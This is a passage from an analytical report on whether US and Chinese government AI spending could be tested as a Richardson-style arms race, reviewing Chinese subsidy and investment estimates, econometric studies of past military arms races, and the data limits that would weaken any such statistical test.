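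A fall in subsidy figures may not mean that total support has fallen. DiPippo and colleagues argue that Beijing has been replacing budget spending with mandates, for instance by pressing state-owned companies to try newly developed Chinese equipment. The companies then bear much of the cost, which subsidy figures don't include.

### Estimates for the whole economy

Two studies have estimated China's total spending on industrial policy. *Red Ink* (2022), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, put it at at least 1.7% of GDP in 2019, compared with 0.39% in the United States. In 2025, three economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that it was about 4% of GDP in 2023. DiPippo, who co-wrote *Red Ink*, and his RAND colleagues compare the two studies.

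| | CSIS | IMF |
|---|---|---|
| Year measured | 2019 | 2023 |
| Share of Chinese GDP | At least 1.7% | About 4% |
| Counted in both | Cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit, cheap land | The same |
| Counted in one only | Government research funding, state investment funds, net payables of state-owned companies, debt exchanged for shares | – |
| Left out of both | Procurement preferences, regulatory protection, rules requiring local production | The same |

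The IMF study counts fewer kinds of support than the CSIS study, but its total is more than twice as large. According to DiPippo and colleagues, this is because it puts a higher value on cheap credit and land and assumes that unlisted companies receive subsidies at the same rate as listed ones. They also write that the CSIS figure excludes implicit support. That seems inconsistent with their own list of what the figure counts, which includes cheap credit and land, the main examples of implicit support.

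The IMF's second assumption probably overstates cash subsidies. Listed companies earn about a quarter of Chinese manufacturing revenue, so they would receive about a quarter of the subsidies if every manufacturer were subsidized at the same rate. DiPippo and colleagues cite a study which found that listed companies received roughly 30% to 50% of industrial subsidies from 2007 to 2013. With those shares, extrapolating from listed companies would overstate the total by a factor of 1.2 to 2. This check is rough because the revenue share comes from a much later year.

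Neither study gives a figure for AI. Both add up support by type, so separating out the AI share would require knowing which companies received each type and what they used it for. Company accounts rarely give that much detail. For example, a chipmaker may report a single subsidy for a factory that makes both AI chips and parts for washing machines.

The data on listed companies also miss much of the AI industry. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are listed outside mainland China, as are the AI laboratories Zhipu and MiniMax, while DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not listed at all. AI's share of the economy is also a poor guide to its share of subsidies, because industrial policy is meant to favour some industries over others. The two estimates differ by 2.3% of GDP, which would have been about 3.2 trillion yuan in 2025, more than twice what all levels of government in China spent on science.

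### When the state owns the bank or the builder

Company investment in AI is now much larger than any estimate of public spending on AI research. *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026 by the American research firm Rhodium Group, projects that Chinese AI infrastructure spending will rise by 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and that American data-centre investment will be around $800 billion.

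Rhodium surveyed 13 companies: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, the equipment maker Huawei, three telecom operators (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom), two AI laboratories (Zhipu and MiniMax) and four data-centre operators. Rhodium describes all 13 as listed companies, although Huawei is not. The spending total also seems to include ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which is not among the 13 but contributes more to the 2026 increase than any other company.

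Other totals for Chinese AI investment vary with the companies they cover. For 2025, Rhodium's figures imply about 460 billion yuan. Researchers at Renmin University expected 490 billion from the leading technology companies and the three telecom operators, according to China Banking News. UBS estimated capital spending by leading internet companies alone at about 400 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*. Bank of America thought the national figure might reach 700 billion, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*.

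How much of this money counts as the state's depends on how one treats state banks and state-owned companies. Suppose a company builds a data centre for 10 billion yuan. It pays 4 billion from its own earnings and borrows 6 billion from a state bank at 2.5%, when a private lender would have charged 4.5%. The table shows what counts as state spending under different rules, in billions of yuan.

| Rule | A state telecom operator builds it | A private company builds it |
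|---|---|---|
| Only money from government budgets | 0 | 0 |
| Interest saved in the first year | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Loans from state banks | 6 | 6 |
| Investment by state-owned companies | 10 | 0 |
| Investment by state-owned companies or with state loans | 10 | 6 |

The rule used to divide the Rhodium total between state and private spending can matter more than everything in the research budgets. Each tenth of the 932 billion yuan that is counted as state rather than private spending adds $14 billion to the state total, about three and a half times NITRD's figure for fiscal 2024. China Mobile alone plans to spend more than 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) on AI computing in 2027, according to *China Mobile's US$75 billion 2027 procurement plan signals a seismic shift* (Li, 2026).

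There is a reasonable case for counting the telecom operators' investment as state spending, because the state owns the operators and may be directing some of it. *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* (Tomás, 2026) describes a reported national data-centre plan under which at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers. If Beijing orders an operator to build, the government has made the decision even though the operator pays.

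But the operators also sell computing to customers, and some of their data centres would make commercial sense without any instructions from the government. State ownership also does not always mean central direction. ChinaTalk's *China's SME Industrial Policy in 5 Charts* studied companies that make chipmaking equipment and found no correlation between Beijing's investments and those of state-owned companies, in either the companies they chose or the timing. That is one small industry, and telecom operators may be under closer control, but the finding is a good reason not to treat every yuan that a state-owned company invests as a decision by the Chinese government.

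Sorting investments by who decided on them, rather than by who owned the money, would give a better test for a reciprocal buildup, but it is much harder to find out who made each decision. A sensible compromise would be to report the operators' spending separately and check whether including it changes the result.

Loans are a weaker candidate for state spending. As with guidance funds, the subsidy is a better measure than the full amount. A loan's subsidy is the discount from the interest rate a private lender would have charged, if that rate can be found. Tencent's long-term yuan loans had a median interest rate of 2.8% in 2025, and the five largest American cloud companies paid an average of about 4.4% on their long-term bonds, according to Huxiu. The 1.6-point difference doesn't measure the subsidy, because interest rates are generally lower in China.

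Rhodium Group's *The Banks Behind the China Shock* argues that Beijing has turned banks into policy tools and made capital artificially cheap. On this view, the general interest rate is itself a subsidy. But cheap loans can also reflect weak demand. Rhodium Group's *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026) notes that banks are finding fewer customers willing to pay more than 3%. It says the more significant change is that a rising share of loans goes to state-owned companies, which can press banks for lower rates. If so, a state-owned telecom operator probably gets a larger discount than a private AI laboratory.

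Not all bank lending is state lending. ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion outside mainland China in September 2026 from about 30 banks. Counting the whole loan as Chinese state support would require knowing which banks took part and how much each lent.

Some state lending is explicitly for AI. Bank of China and Agricultural Bank of China have begun to offer credit based on a company's computing power or its use of tokens, the units of text that AI models process. According to Caixin's *Chinese Banks Launch ‘Token Loans’ to Fund AI Firms* (2026), borrowers typically get several million yuan. A thousand loans of 5 million yuan would come to 5 billion yuan, about 0.5% of the Rhodium total. Small technology companies of all kinds owed banks far more, 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, but that debt built up over years and is a poor measure of lending for AI.

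American policy can change Chinese AI investment without any response from Beijing. Tencent's capital spending declined gradually in 2025 because the company had trouble getting AI chips, amid conflicting signals about US export controls. Rhodium expects faster growth in 2026, partly because Chinese chip production has risen and access to Nvidia's H200 chips appears to be easing. In a statistical test, that growth could look like a reaction to American spending even if companies were only buying chips that had become available.

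### Estimates of the government's share

The most specific estimates of the government's share concern equity investment. In its article on the Rhodium study, Huxiu reports that government guidance funds and investment platforms have provided 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023, and that mostly state-owned banks have provided another 14%. Direct government investment accounts for about 30% of investment in AI cloud computing. Most of the money for AI models and applications is private.

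These percentages describe who bought shares in companies, so they don't apply to the 932 billion yuan, which is mainly what companies spend on data centres and equipment. Much of that spending comes from companies' own earnings and from loans, so a company such as Alibaba can build a data centre without selling shares.

The state's share of Chinese venture capital depends heavily on which investors count as "government". Government-led funds provided 41% of the capital invested in private equity and venture funds in 2023, according to Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away*. Adding state-owned companies raises the share to 78%. Leia Wang puts the share for all state-owned capital at 82% in 2024. These figures cover all industries, not only AI, and private investment had fallen sharply, so the state's share could rise without the state investing more.

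The security intelligence company Recorded Future tried to compare US and Chinese government funding directly in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). It looked at China's National Natural Science Foundation, three AI-focused institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the AI Megaproject and state laboratories. It estimated, with low confidence, that China's central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI-related research, roughly as much as US agencies outside the Pentagon do.

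Parts of Recorded Future's method are guesswork. Two organisations that supervise nearly half of the state laboratories had budgeted 2.4 billion yuan for related research. Recorded Future reasoned that if every laboratory received the same amount, about 29% of this would go to information and communications technology. That is roughly 0.7 billion yuan, and only some of it would be for AI.

Recorded Future also judged that overall government-led AI funding is probably higher in China than in the United States once local money is included. This judgment is based mainly on an estimate that guidance funds invest about $16 billion a year in AI-related companies, broadly defined. If governments supply only the usual planned share of 20% to 30% of that money, public funding through these funds is $3 billion to $5 billion a year, and the Chinese lead becomes much less certain.

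These shares can also go out of date quickly. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI raised a combined 9 billion yuan from private equity and venture investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, they raised 179 billion yuan, including proceeds from stock market listings and later share sales.

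## Statistical tests of reciprocal spending in earlier arms races

Researchers have fitted Richardson's equations to military budgets for decades. Their data are much better than the data available on AI spending, because most governments publish a military budget every year and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compiles the figures under a single definition. But researchers have rarely found a stable reaction to a rival's spending.

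### How the tests work

The simplest test is a regression on the rival's lagged spending. A regression finds the coefficients that make an equation fit past data as closely as possible, and "lagged" means taken from an earlier period. With yearly data, Richardson's American equation becomes

xₜ − xₜ₋₁ = kyₜ₋₁ − αxₜ₋₁ + g + eₜ

The left side is this year's change in American spending, and the right side uses last year's levels. The error term eₜ covers everything the equation leaves out. If the estimate of k is positive and too large to be likely by chance, the data are consistent with an American reaction.

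A Granger causality test checks whether one country's past spending helps predict another's. A researcher first forecasts American spending from its own past, then adds past Chinese spending to the forecast. If the forecast improves by more than chance would explain, Chinese spending "Granger-causes" American spending. This can happen even if the United States isn't reacting to China, for example if a common shock changes China's budget a year before the American one.

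Cointegration applies to series that keep growing. Two budgets that both rise for 30 years will be highly correlated even if they are unrelated. They are cointegrated if neither returns to a fixed level but some combination of them does, such as the first budget minus half the second. That suggests the budgets are linked, though the link could be a third country that both governments fear.

All these tests depend on many choices, and Smith lists several, including whether to measure spending in dollars or as a share of GDP, which exchange rate to use, how many years of lag to allow and what else to control for. A finding of no reaction could mean that Richardson was wrong or that the researcher made a poor choice, while a finding of a reaction could come from changing the choices until the expected result appeared. A country's spending last year also predicts this year's so well that it leaves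 little for the rival's spending to explain.

### Cold War budgets

By 1981 researchers had often applied the Richardson model to arms races, seldom with satisfactory results. Stephen Majeski and David Jones tried to explain why in *Arms Race Modeling*, which found no interaction in most of its twelve supposed arms races. They considered that the states might not be racing, or might be racing in a way that Richardson's equations don't describe.

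They found evidence of both. Even in the pairs whose spending did interact, the data did not support Richardson's version of the reaction. Majeski and Jones proposed starting from a distributed lag model, a more general equation in which a state can react to several past years of its rival's spending, with a separate coefficient for each year. A plain Richardson regression can therefore fail even where the reaction is real.

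In *Defense budget interactions revisited*, Shishko (1977) re-estimated for RAND an earlier model by Despres and Dhrymes of the United States, the Soviet Union and China, using new CIA figures for Soviet spending. He also tried estimating all the equations together. If American and Soviet spending affect each other at the same time, estimating one equation at a time can confuse the effect of American spending on Soviet spending with the reverse effect.

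Neither the old technique nor the new one gave estimates useful for choosing an American strategy. Shishko suspected that the model described the world badly. He suggested modelling particular areas of military competition instead. He also suggested allowing for different response times and for systematic mistakes about the rival, such as American fears of Soviet bomber and missile leads that were never found.

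The CIA's figures were also disputed. The Heritage Foundation's *The Reagan Defense Budget* says work by William T. Lee, a former CIA analyst, led the agency to double its estimate of Soviet military spending in the 1970s. The growth rate was uncertain too. Heritage's *Assessing Defense Spending* gives a minimum of 4% to 5% a year over 15 years, but says Lee calculated 8% to 10%. Heritage, a conservative think tank, was arguing that the United States spent too little on defence.

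Doubling every figure in the Soviet series would do little harm to a Richardson test. The American reaction coefficient k would halve and the Soviet coefficient l would double, but their product would stay the same, so the stability of the race would not change. Disagreement about the growth rate does more harm. At 4% to 5% a year, Soviet spending would have roughly doubled in 15 years, while at 8% to 10% it would have grown to between 3.2 and 4.2 times its starting level. An American budget that seemed to keep pace with one of these series would not keep pace with the other.

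It isn't clear that the corrected figures are the right ones to use. For the years before the revision, the American equation should arguably use the old estimates, while the Soviet equation should use what Moscow actually spent, so no single series is right for both.

Beaver (2024), in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, argues that today's debate about Chinese military spending closely mirrors the Cold War debate about Soviet spending. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) warns that underestimating China's spending could lead Washington to invest too little, while overestimating it could lead Washington to spend on the wrong threats.

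### India and Pakistan

*Rivalry Dynamics* (Sheikh, Sultan and colleagues, 2024) lists nine earlier statistical studies of India and Pakistan, with conflicting results on whether each country's military spending responds to the other's. A response should be likely to show up in this case, because the two countries have fought four wars and have been building up their forces against each other since 1947.

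| Published | Years covered | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1949–73 | Richardson regressions | Reaction coefficients are negative |
| 1990 | 1960–85 | Extended Richardson model | Pakistan reacts, India does not |
| 1994 | 1947–90 | Richardson model with hostile intentions | Both react to hostile acts, but negatively to spending |
| 2000 | 1962–96 | Cointegration | Both react |
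| 2003 | 1949–99 | Non-linear model | The budgets have a non-linear link |
| 2006 | 1949–2003 | Granger causality | Each budget helps to predict the other |
| 2007 | 1962–2003 | Cointegration | No long-run link |
| 2015 | 1972–2010 | Regression allowing for two-way effects | The two are in an arms race |
| 2020 | 1960–2016 | Granger causality | India's budget helps to predict Pakistan's, but not the reverse |

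The 2000 and 2007 studies are the most informative to compare because Paul Dunne and Ron Smith worked on both, using similar methods and data starting in 1962. The relationship between the two countries' spending disappeared with seven more years of data. Smith places the break after 1997, about when both countries went nuclear. Nuclear weapons may have changed how much each country needed to match the other's conventional forces, or the earlier relationship may have been a coincidence. The period covered can't be the whole explanation, because the 2006 study also used data up to 2003 and found effects in both directions.

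The 1994 result suggests that budgets may be the wrong measure. Both governments spent more when the other behaved aggressively, but each tended to spend less when the other's military budget rose. A test that used only budgets would have missed the hostile reaction or got its direction wrong.

Sheikh and colleagues also ran their own tests on Indian and Pakistani data from 1972 to 2020. In their basic Richardson regression, an extra dollar of spending by either country added about 7 cents to the other's growth in spending the next year. The coefficients on each country's own past spending were −0.10 for India and −0.89 for Pakistan. These figures put kl/αβ at about 0.06, so a full round of reactions would add very little to an initial increase and would not produce a runaway race.

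Even this small reaction is uncertain. The Indian equation explains only 4% of the variation in yearly changes in spending. That figure is also inconsistent with the equation's reported F-statistic, which measures whether an equation explains more than chance would. The paper reports an F-statistic of 4.46, but explaining 4% of the variation in 48 yearly changes implies one of about 0.9.

### American and Chinese military budgets

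The best-known result for China links its military spending to economic growth. Gentilucci (2021), in *A causality analysis. Military expenditures and economic growth in USA and China*, used Granger tests on annual data from 1989 to 2018. Past Chinese GDP helped to predict Chinese military spending (p < 0.0001), but past military spending did not significantly help to predict GDP. In the United States, each helped to predict the other. Furuoka, Oishi and Karim also found that causality in China ran from economic development to military spending, and that the two were cointegrated.

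Gentilucci's test included each country's own GDP and military spending but not its rival's spending. It therefore can't show whether China reacts to US spending, so it doesn't support Gentilucci's conclusion that Chinese military spending has been "only a response to economic growth".

The test also had little data, with at most 24 usable years to estimate the 13 coefficients in the Chinese military equation. Gentilucci estimates that unexpected changes in GDP account for 72% of the unexpected variation in Chinese military spending after eight years, compared with 47% in the United States. But the 95% confidence intervals run from 45% to 99% for China and from 4% to 91% for the United States, so the difference could easily be chance. The journal article *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (2026) covers the same countries and years with the same methods, so it should not count as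 independent confirmation.

A few studies have tested for reactions more directly. For China, Yu and Sun (1999), in *Determinants of China's Military Expenditures*, studied 1965 to 1993 and found that spending rose with both China's national income and its rivals' military spending. The leadership's turn from preparing for war to economic development after 1979 reduced spending, while border wars with the Soviet Union and Vietnam had no significant effect. This is evidence that China reacted to at least some of its rivals, but in those years they included the Soviet Union, so we can infer little from it about how China responds to the United States today.

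Yu and Sun got similar results from official Chinese figures and from higher American government figures. They suggest that the gap between the two may be systematic. If the official figures were always half the true ones, for example, the two series would rise and fall together, and either could be used to test what drives changes in spending. A gap that widened or narrowed over time would be a much bigger problem for such a test.

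*The US Demand for Defense Spending* (Tüzün, 2018) estimates how the share of GDP that the United States spends on defence responds to the Chinese and Russian shares. It uses rolling windows, estimating the equation on one span of years, then moving the span forward and estimating it again, so that the coefficients can change. The US share responded to both rivals' shares after 2000, but only to China's after 2012, when the Obama administration was shifting its attention to Asia.

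*Time Varying Determinants of US Demand for Defense Spending* (Yalta and Tüzün, 2021) used annual data from 1967 to 2018 and again found that the Russian and Chinese shares affected American spending. Economic growth, the election cycle and the previous level of American military spending also affected it. The signs and sizes of these effects varied considerably over the period.

These are the most direct signs of an American reaction to China, but there are reasons to be careful. Tüzün notes that China's military share of GDP has stayed at around 2% since 1992, so the variable meant to explain American budgets has barely changed. American spending also rose in the 2000s because of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Both studies estimate only the American reaction, so even if their results are correct, they don't show whether China responds to American spending.

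*The spillover effects of military spending across superpowers using the TVP-VAR approach* (Vo, Tran and Cao, 2025) covers many countries and measures how much of the unexpected variation in each one's military share of GDP came from shocks to the others. The United States was the largest source of these spillovers and China the largest recipient. American shocks explained about 17% of the variation in China's share.

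This should not be taken as evidence of rivalry. Canada was the second-largest source, far ahead of Russia, and the largest influences on American spending were India, Canada and Britain, none of them a military rival of the United States. The method is probably picking up shared events. A global recession, for instance, raises military spending as a share of GDP in many countries at once by lowering GDP. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives its period as both 1997–2022 and 1960–2021, and its average spillover index of 83.84% lies outside the range it reports for the same index, 89.37% to 94.23%.

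*China, India and the contest for the Indo-Pacific* (2019) reports no econometric evidence that Chinese and Indian military budgets interact, although the two countries fought a war in 1962 and still dispute their border.

### What a link to GDP rules out

In Gentilucci's figures, China's military spending fell from 2.5% of GDP in 1989 to 1.9% in 2018. At the 1989 share, China would have spent nearly a third more in 2018 than it did. An all-out effort to match the United States would probably have raised the share, so the decline is decent evidence against one.

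It is much weaker evidence against a reaction of any kind. Tüzün calculates that Chinese military spending rose by 693% in constant prices between 1994 and 2016, while its share of GDP hardly changed. A government whose economy is growing quickly could decide that 2% of GDP is enough to close the gap with a rival over time. Its budget would follow GDP almost perfectly, even though it chose 2% rather than 1% because of the rivalry.

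Growth can also determine how strongly a country can afford to react to a rival. If two governments are equally worried about a rival but only one has a growing economy, that one will probably increase its military budget more. In a regression, GDP would correctly account for the difference, but it would not explain why the government spent its new money on weapons. Leaving GDP out causes the opposite problem, because an increase caused by growth could then look like a reaction to a rival whose budget happened to be rising too.

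*Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (Castillo, Lowell and colleagues, 2001), a RAND study, covers France, Germany, Japan, Russia and the United States between 1870 and 1939. It found no general positive relationship between output and military spending, even allowing for lags of several years. The best predictor of a country's military spending was its spending the year before.

### Why the results are weak

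One explanation is that countries do react to each other's spending, but how they react changes over time. Using a single coefficient for 1962 to 2003 means assuming that India responded to Pakistan in the same way before and after both tested nuclear weapons. Rolling windows relax that assumption, but each window covers fewer years, so the estimates are less precise.

Expectations are another of the econometric problems surveyed in *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000). If the United States expects China to increase its spending next year, it may raise its own budget now. Because the US increase comes first, a Granger test could indicate that China is reacting to the United States, when the United States is actually reacting to the increase it expects from China.

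Most states also have more than one rival, so a two-country test can miss a reaction to a third country or attribute it to the wrong one. Vision of Humanity's *Rising military spending in a fragmenting world* describes current military spending as a set of overlapping regional rivalries rather than a single arms race. Smith points out that three states can have an unstable arms race even when each pair would be stable on its own.

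Military budgets may not measure threats, because two countries can get very different forces for the same money. Castillo and colleagues found no consistent link between military spending and the number of soldiers in rival states. After studying each country's history in three periods, however, they judged that fear of other states had helped to drive spending in 12 of the 15 cases. Those judgments are less exact than a regression coefficient, but in making them the researchers could consider alliances, territorial disputes and other sources of fear that troop numbers don't capture.

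The equations may be wrong, or there may be too little data to tell. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, complained that researchers often had to apply "almost ridiculously oversimplified models to short series of unreliable data". He noted that with six observations and four explanatory variables, an equation has to explain more than 99% of the variation for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A researcher may have to leave out a variable that clearly matters because including it would make the model impossible to estimate.

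More data won't fix every problem. The effects of a war or an economic crisis can last for several years, so the error in one year's equation is often related to the error in the next. Rattinger shows what this does in a simple model where spending depends only on its own past. Let a be the true effect of last year's spending and ρ the link between successive errors. Even with unlimited data, an ordinary regression would estimate

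(a + ρ)/(1 + ρa)

If a and ρ are both 0.5, the estimate of a is 0.8, which makes spending look much more dependent on its own past than it is. In an arms race model, such an error can also distort the estimated reaction to the rival.

Some scholars reject the idea of action and reaction altogether. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, argued that countries arm mainly for internal reasons, and thought that histories of individual weapons systems had shown the idea to be "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". Given the statistical record, anyone who assumes a reaction needs other evidence for it. But the record doesn't prove Senghaas right, because a bad measure or the wrong lag can hide a real reaction.

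Smith still defends the Richardson model, mostly as a way to organise questions. He compares it to supply and demand curves, which economists use to think about markets without expecting two fixed lines to describe every market exactly. Arms races may depend too much on particular people and circumstances to follow general laws, but writing down the equations forces a researcher to specify who is reacting, to what, and how quickly.

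How long each government takes to respond to its rival can change what the model predicts. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a delay between a change in the rival's arms and the response to it. If the delay exceeds a critical threshold, an otherwise stable equilibrium becomes unstable. To apply this result to a real rivalry, a researcher would need to know each government's response time. Yearly budget totals can show this only roughly.

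## Whether the AI spending series can support such a test

Nobody appears to have published a statistical test of whether American and Chinese government spending on AI respond to each other. The most basic obstacle is that China has no yearly series of government AI spending. Even if it had one, the American figures cover so few years that a regression would probably detect only a very strong reaction.

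### The nearest published work

The closest thing to such a test uses scientific publications instead of spending. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, ran Granger tests on countries' shares of the world's AI publications. Past American shares helped to predict China's share (p = 0.017), while the test of whether past Chinese shares helped to predict the American share narrowly missed the usual 5% level (p = 0.061). But these were two of 12 tests, covering every pairing of China, the United States, the European Union and India in both directions. At the 5% level, that many tests produce 0.6 false positives on average even if no country affects any other. Correcting for this lowers the threshold to 0.0042, so the first result is no longer significant.

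Shares also have to add up to 100%. If Chinese researchers publish more, the American share falls even if American researchers publish as much as before, so the two series can be correlated just because of arithmetic. Hung treats the results only as a source of hypotheses.

In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019) counted papers rather than shares. American output grew by about 11% a year from 1962 to 2018. Chinese output grew by about 34% a year until it caught up with American output in 2008, then by about 7.5%. They found nothing that looked like the start of a competition between the two research communities. But their data leave out papers in Chinese, and they note that private interest in AI could be obscuring any effect of government priorities.

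No known study of government action has estimated a reaction coefficient either. SETA's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Dynamics* (2024) applies an action-reaction model to the two countries, looking at the magnitude and timing of their moves, their awareness of each other and their motives. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports on a study that scored each country yes or no on five conditions and concluded that government investment and military integration were decisive for AI leadership. A single score per country on each condition can't show whether one government's investment changed the other's.

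### The candidate series

| Country | Series | Years | Only AI? | What it counts | Breaks and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | NITRD actual figures | Fiscal 2019–24 | Yes | Research budgets | Defence enters in 2021; NIH keeps revising its AI share |
| US | Stanford HAI award count | 2013–24 | Yes | Grants, contracts, other transactions | Depends on how agencies describe awards |
| China | Acharya and Arnold's estimate | 2018 | Yes | Public research spending | One year, with a wide range |
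| China | Colvin and colleagues' estimate | About 2018 | Yes | Core AI in a few central programmes | One total, partly multi-year money |
| China | Science foundation grants matching AI keywords | 2014–18 | Roughly | Basic research grants | Keywords catch other sciences |
| China | Finance Ministry science spending | Yearly | No | All science and technology | AI share unknown |
| China | Beraja and colleagues' guidance fund investments | To mid-2023 | Very broadly | Stakes in companies | Yearly values only in a chart; mixes public and other money |
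| China | Military award notices | 2023–24 | Yes | Contracts | January–April 2023 missing |

Stanford HAI's count of American awards is the only long series on either government's AI spending, but it is poorly suited to detecting a reaction to China. Grants made up about 86% of the total in 2024, and the health department and the National Science Foundation funded 79% of those grants. The Pentagon accounted for about 12% of the total. If it had doubled its AI awards that year in response to China, the total would have risen by about 12%, which is less than it grew in every year since 2016.

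Stanford HAI also counts money from an award only after AI first appears in it, so relabelling an old project as AI adds to the series' growth.

### How strong a reaction would have to be

If someone produced a Chinese series for the same twelve years, there would be eleven usable observations, because the first year has no previous year. Estimating the three coefficients in the yearly version of Richardson's equation (k, α and g) would leave eight degrees of freedom, meaning eight observations more than the minimum needed to estimate them.

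The relevant measure is the partial correlation between Chinese spending and the next change in American spending, meaning the correlation that remains after removing whatever American spending's own past explains. For a result to be significant at the 5% level, this has to exceed

t/√(t² + d) = 2.306/√(2.306² + 8) ≈ 0.63

where d is the degrees of freedom and 2.306 is the critical value of the t-statistic for eight of them. In other words, Chinese spending would have to account for about 40% of the variation that the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

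The estimate from one sample can be well above or below the true value, so a real reaction may miss this threshold by chance. The table gives the approximate chances of detecting reactions of different strengths, assuming perfect data and independent errors.

| True partial correlation | Chance of detection with 11 observations | Observations needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13% | 86 |
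| 0.5 | 31% | 30 |
| 0.7 | 63% | 15 |

The existing series are shorter. Beraja and colleagues' data stop in mid-2023 and overlap with the American awards for at most ten complete years, which raises the threshold to 0.71. NITRD's six actual figures would leave two degrees of freedom and a threshold of 0.95. Only four of those figures include defence, and they give three observations for three coefficients, so the equation would fit perfectly whatever the numbers were.

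It might seem better to skip the regression and check whether the two budgets rise together. Here are two invented ones:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 22 | 23 | 26 | 27 | 30 | 31 |
| State B | 20 | 22 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 38 | 40 | 46 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 62 |

Suppose state A increases its budget by 1 and 3 in alternate years, while state B increases its budget by 2 a year for two years, then by 6 a year for two years, and repeats. Neither state responds to the other, yet the correlation between their budgets is 0.99. Almost any two steadily growing series will be highly correlated. The correlation between the yearly changes in the two budgets is −0.10, so comparing changes avoids mistaking shared growth for a response. Unfortunately, it also makes errors in the data matter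 more, because a change calculated from two estimates contains the errors of both.

### Errors in the Chinese figures

Acharya and Arnold's high estimate of Chinese spending on civilian AI research in 2018 is 3.4 times their low estimate. American awards have at most roughly doubled in a year, so the uncertainty about this single Chinese figure is larger than any yearly change in the American series.

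Estimates of Cold War military spending appeared more precise than those of AI spending. The CIA said its estimates of Soviet defence spending were accurate to within 15% for each year of the 1970s, which would make the high end only 1.35 times the low end. *The Imaginary Defense Gap*, a critique of those estimates, questions whether they were that accurate.

As with the Soviet estimates, an error that doubled every figure would do little harm. The trouble comes from errors that differ from year to year. American budgets don't respond to a random mistake in an estimate of Chinese spending, so such mistakes add movement to the Chinese series that has no American counterpart. The estimated reaction then shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, the regression estimates

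k × V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of true Chinese spending and E is the variance of the errors.

A rough calculation of the effect assumes that Acharya and Arnold's range covers 95% of the possible errors and that each year's error is independent. In logarithms, which treat a doubling and a halving as changes of equal size, the standard deviation of the error is then about 0.31 for one year and 0.44 for the growth between two years. The growth of American awards had a standard deviation of about 0.24. If true Chinese growth varied as much, V/(V + E) would be about 0.24, so a reaction coefficient of 0.5 would come out at about 0.12. A true partial correlation of 0.5 would fall to roughly 0.24, and the chance of detecting it would fall from 31% to about 10%.

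That assumption is pessimistic because a team that used the same method every year would repeat many of its mistakes, and repeated mistakes distort the test less. But no team has produced comparable estimates for even two years, so nobody knows how much of the error would repeat.

Errors can also make a reaction appear in the data when none occurred. Jacobsen (1986), in *Les dépenses militaires soviétiques ou le fardeau de la défense soviétique*, argued that official Western estimates of Soviet military spending reflected Western politics more than Soviet reality. Suppose true Chinese AI spending stays at 5 every year, but an alarming news story leads analysts to raise their estimate to 10 and Congress to add 1 to the next American budget. The data would then show Chinese spending rising by 5 just before American spending rises by 1, which suggests a reaction coefficient of 0.2 even though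 Chinese spending didn't change.

The two biases work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. General Jamieson's forecast of $70 billion in Chinese AI spending by 2020 shows that very high figures can circulate at a time of alarm, and a series compiled from published claims would include that forecast.

Mistakes in the American series cause a different problem, because a regression could count them as cost pressure, Richardson's α. For example, ARPA-E's reported AI research fell to zero in fiscal 2020, probably because the agency changed how it filled in a form.

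### Common shocks

Better data would not solve the problem that American and Chinese officials follow the same technical news. Ish and colleagues found a dramatic shift in AI research topics in both countries around 1990, which they connect to a surge of interest in neural networks. If both governments had raised their research budgets then, the increases would have looked like a race even if neither government was reacting to the other.

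Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had its breakthrough in about 2012. Hung finds that the trends in publication share for China, India and the European Union all changed most sharply that year, but the American trend changed most in 2006. For China, 2012 marks the end of an earlier expansion rather than the start of its present lead. Publication shares are therefore weak evidence that deep learning affected China and the United States at the same time, though it remains an obvious candidate for a common influence.

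A common shock can look like one country reacting to the other. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A Chinese city with money already in a guidance fund could respond in 2023. American agencies had submitted their fiscal 2024 requests in September 2022, so their first ordinary requests after the release were for fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024. If ChatGPT made both governments equally eager to spend on AI and neither paid attention to the other, Chinese spending would still rise first, and a Granger test could indicate that the United States was following China.

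A researcher can allow for ChatGPT by adding a variable that is 0 before 2023 and 1 from 2023 on. This uses another degree of freedom and raises the threshold from 0.63 to 0.67. It also assumes that the shock had a single, permanent effect, which is very hard to check with only two American values after 2022.

The release of a cheap, capable reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 is harder to classify. Both governments learned something about what AI could do, which makes the release a common shock, but Washington also learned something about China in particular. A later increase in the American budget could be a response to the technology, to China, or to both. The American award series ends in 2024, so it can't yet help separate these explanations.

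### Choosing the lag

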